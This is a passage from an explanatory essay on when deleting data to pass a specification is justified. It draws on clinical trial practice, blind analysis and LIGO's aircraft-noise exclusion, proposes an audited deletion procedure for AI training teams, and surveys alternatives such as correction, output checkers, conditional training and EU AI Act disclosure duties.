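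- measured the entry requirement before randomisation,
- can detect violations completely objectively,
- scrutinise all patients equally, and
- exclude every violation they detect.

These conditions apply to training records with little change. The first condition is close to input-based deletion, since a fact that staff recorded before treatment can't depend on how the treatment turned out. In the example of the worn sensor, engineers broke the third condition by investigating only the stops that the sensor had recorded as long.

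Trials also separate decisions about the data from knowledge of the result. In a blind review, statisticians look for problems in the data before they learn which patients received which treatment. They also finalise the analysis plan before the treatments are revealed, and the trial keeps formal records of when each happened. If the plan has no rule for outliers, E9 asks for one analysis with the actual values and at least one that removes or reduces the outliers' effect, with a discussion of any difference. During many trials, an independent committee monitors the results so that the people running the trial don't have to see them.

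Including every patient in a trial's analysis makes a real effect harder to detect. If a fifth of the patients on a drug stop taking it and get no benefit, the average benefit shrinks to 80% of its full size, and the trial needs about 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many patients to have the same chance of detecting it.

Keeping all the data isn't always the cautious choice either. When patients in a drug trial don't take their drugs, the two treatments look more alike. This makes it harder for a company to show that its drug is better, but easier to show that it is no worse. Similarly, a test with many faulty records could help a developer show that a new model is no less safe than the old one.

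Researchers also don't always follow their written plans. *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses* compared trials with their plans and found 89 unexplained departures. In 12 of them, the researchers had excluded patients for reasons that weren't in the plan.

### Blind analysis and an aircraft

Physicists often avoid steering a measurement towards the value they expect by not learning the result until the analysis is complete, a practice described in Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*. UBC's physics lecture *Blind Analyses* adds that experimenters commit in advance to publishing whatever result they get, although they may still correct mistakes. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends the method to psychologists and says it takes at least two parties: a data manager who disguises the data and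 an analyst who designs the analysis.

MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) mention two obstacles to wider use of blind analysis. Someone has to disguise the data without destroying the features the analysis needs, and researchers have little incentive to adopt a method that makes a desirable result harder to get. The rules fixed beforehand may also fail to cover what the data turn out to contain.

This happened to researchers at LIGO, the US gravitational-wave observatory, as they describe in *Upper limits on gravitational wave bursts in LIGO's second science run*. In early 2003 they searched for short bursts of gravitational waves with three detectors, two in Hanford, Washington, and one in Livingston, Louisiana. They used about 10% of the data to choose their methods and left it out of the final result.

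They also considered excluding data from moments when other instruments at the sites had picked up a disturbance. They thought a good rule would remove at least 20% of the false alarms and discard no more than a few percent of the observing time. The best candidate removed about 15% of the false alarms and 5% of the observing time, so they rejected it. They also added artificial signals to check whether a real gravitational wave could trigger its own exclusion, and found one instrument channel where it could.

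The search of the remaining data produced 16 events, one of which passed a test of whether the signals matched at all three detectors. The chance of such an event arising from unrelated noise was only about 5%, so the researchers treated it as a possible detection and looked for another explanation. Microphones at Hanford had recorded tens of seconds of loud noise at the time, and its pitch changed from building to building as expected for an aircraft approaching the nearby airport at Pasco. During the run, the researchers had deliberately made noise near the detectors to measure its effect, and the results showed that the aircraft could account for the signal at Hanford. The much weaker signal at Livingston looked like ordinary noise.

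A strictly blind analysis would have counted the event, because no earlier rule excluded it, but the analysts found it unacceptable to keep treating an aircraft as a possible gravitational wave. They excluded every period of the run in which a Hanford microphone had picked up similar noise, whether or not that period contained an event. This removed 0.7% of the observing time.

They then raised the upper limit to allow for having invented the rule after seeing the event. Simulations showed that calculating it at a 92% confidence level would give at least the 90% confidence they had planned. This gave an upper limit of 0.26 strong bursts a day. By the standard tables for their method, the limit would have been about 0.25 if they had dropped the event without this allowance, and about 0.43 if they had kept it.

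A team can sometimes justify deleting data after seeing the result. LIGO's researchers had evidence from separate instruments, had measured the mechanism, and applied their rule to the whole run. They also fixed the problem before the next run by making the detectors 100 to 1,000 times less sensitive to sound. *PlaneMon* (Goetz and Riles) describes a program that flags data recorded while aircraft pass, so later analysts can see both the data and the warning.

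### A procedure for a training team

A team that trains models could combine these rules as follows.

1. Classify the specification by what the suspect records are about. If it is a claim about the world, every step below applies. If it is a rule for conduct or a requirement that the model lack some knowledge, true records may go. The team then writes down what content it is targeting, instead of a cause, and which abilities the model must keep.
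2. Write the deletion rule before the first test, preferably as code, and run it on records already known to be genuine. If it deletes many of them, it needs changing, just as LIGO's researchers had to avoid the channel that could exclude a real wave.
3. Set a cap on deletions from evidence about how often records are wrong, such as an audit or a sensor's maintenance history. If the team reaches the cap, it stops and investigates instead of raising it.
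4. Require an assignable cause for every outcome-based deletion, and delete every record that the cause covers, including those that help the model pass.
5. Keep the people who judge the records unaware of how each deletion would affect the test. A data manager can give them a mixed list of flagged and unflagged records.
6. Store the deleted records with the reason for each deletion.
7. Log every attempt, including abandoned runs and filters that a colleague tried earlier.
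8. Give the file to an independent reviewer who gains nothing from a pass and can refuse one.

If the team finds no cause, a specification that makes a claim about the world counts as unmet. The team hasn't proved the claim false, but it may not use the pass until it has better evidence. This is stricter than the FDA's rule for inconclusive investigations, but the FDA's example included seven retests of the same material with similar results.

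Writing a rule in advance is not enough, as the earlier rule against stops longer than 60 metres showed, so the fourth step also requires a cause. Deletions based on inputs don't need a cause, but they narrow what the team can claim, so a team that deletes all its wet-road records can't claim anything about wet roads.

Finding causes takes the most time. Investigating 100 long stops, and 100 short ones for comparison, would take 100 hours at half an hour per record. Nobody could investigate each of the millions of documents that a web filter removes, but one cause can affect many records. If a faulty program dropped the word "not" from every page it processed on one day, the team can document the fault once, check a random sample and delete or reprocess that day's pages.

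The law may forbid the team to store some of the data it removes, such as images of child abuse, and a person may have the right to have their data erased. In those cases, the team can keep only a count of the deleted items, the reason and the date. Dangerous biological data may need an archive that only a few people can open.

The record below applies the procedure to the log of 1,000 wet-road stops, with an invented sensor fault.

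| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Specification | At most 5% of wet-road stops run over the set distance (a claim about the world) |
| Result with the full log | 100 of 1,000 stops, or 10.0%: not met |
| Deletion rule | Delete every stop made between a sensor's last passed calibration check and a failed one, whatever the distance. Written on 2 March, before the first training run |
| Cap | 50 records (5%), based on the sensors' maintenance history |
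| Assignable cause | Wheel-speed sensor 3 passed its check at 14:00 on 11 February and failed it at 16:00. Calibration sheets attached |
| Records deleted | All 40 stops from those two hours: 22 long and 18 short |
| Retention ratio, long to short | (78/100) / (882/900) = 0.80 |
| Judges | Two engineers who saw the times and calibration sheets, but not the distances or the test results |
| Storage | Read-only archive, with the original sensor files |
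| Attempts | Two training runs, one before and one after the deletion. None abandoned |
| Result after deletion | 78 of 960 stops, or 8.1%: not met |
| Reviewer | Safety engineer from another department, who approved the deletion |
| Decision | No cause found for the other 78 long stops. The specification is unmet |

The deletion was justified, but the model still fails. To get under 5%, the team would have to delete another 32 long stops. That would exceed the cap, and nobody has found anything wrong with those stops.

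### What to do instead of deleting

Better brakes are probably the best remedy for this car. Other failures need different remedies, most of which keep more of the evidence than deleting data does.

When the true value can be recovered, it is better to correct the data than to delete it. If sensor 3 read exactly two metres too long throughout those two hours, the engineers can subtract two metres from all 40 stops and keep them. A mistaken label is often as easy to fix. Correction matters most for rare conditions, where the log may hold no other record of the same situation. The team should keep the original value beside the corrected one, in case the correction is wrong.

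When there is too little evidence, the remedy is to collect more. Suppose a log holds only 40 stops and three are long, a rate of 7.5%. A car with a true rate of 3% would produce at least three long stops about 12% of the time, so the tested car may well meet a 5% limit. A few hundred more stops would give a much clearer answer, provided that the team decides on the number in advance and includes the first 40 in the total. Otherwise, collecting more stops is another way of testing into compliance.

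Narrowing the conditions of use suits a system that fails too often only in some situations. In the earlier log of 9,000 dry-road and 1,000 wet-road stops, the car's failure rate exceeded the 1.5% limit because a tenth of the wet-road stops ran over. If the car drives only on dry roads, its rate is 1% and it passes. Deleting the wet-road records would give the same figure, but the car would still drive in the rain. The restriction has to work in practice, though. If the car fails to detect 5% of wet roads, about 50 wet-road stops remain and the rate rises to 1.05%.

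To enforce a rule of conduct, a developer can constrain the model's outputs instead of deleting training data. A separate program might check a chatbot's answers about insulin and block dangerous ones. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and the checker catches 95% of those, a dangerous answer still reaches the user one time in 20,000, or more often if people find wordings that fool both the chatbot and the checker. The training data stay intact, but the chatbot itself is still as likely to produce dangerous advice. The method is therefore a poor fit for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the checker.

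Developers can also tag bad text instead of deleting it, which is called conditional training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) tested this on toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code. The researchers scored passages of training text automatically and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. The model learned to predict the text together with its markers, and the researchers then prompted it with the "good" marker to generate new text. This reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten while largely preserving the models' other abilities, the best trade-off among five methods that included filtering. The models were very small, with about 124 million weights.

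Maini and colleagues later used a similar tag on models more than ten times larger. They combined it with rewritten pages and other changes to the data, so the drop in unsafe responses described earlier can't be attributed to the tag alone.

Tagging suits rules of conduct because the model can still learn to recognise bad text. It doesn't work when the specification requires the model not to know something, since the model learns the dangerous facts along with the tag. It can also mislead when the specification is a claim about the world. If the team tagged every long stop as "bad" and then asked the model only for "good" stops, the model would predict no long stops, just as if the team had deleted them. The only advantage over deletion in this case is that the team could reverse the effect without retraining.

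Two other alternatives discussed earlier are reweighting, which can undo a filter's side effects, and adding examples of good conduct, which worked better than deleting bad ones in the experiments on small models.

### What EU law makes developers disclose

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Deleting faulty readings reduces errors, but removing accurate readings because they are unwelcome makes the data less complete. Providers must also describe in their technical documentation how they cleaned the data, and the Act gives outlier detection as an example. Authorities can request this documentation, but the public has no general right to see it.

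Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A team should check which date applies to its system before relying on the delay.

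The other duty, in Article 53, applies to providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. They must publish a summary of the content they used for training. This has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's template for the summary covers the main sources of data and the measures taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content. Providers must also describe their cleaning and filtering methods in technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request, although some open-source models are exempt from this requirement.

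A provider could meet both sets of duties with a general description of its filters. Neither article explicitly requires the provider to keep the deleted records, report how many described failures, or count the retrained models that failed before one passed.
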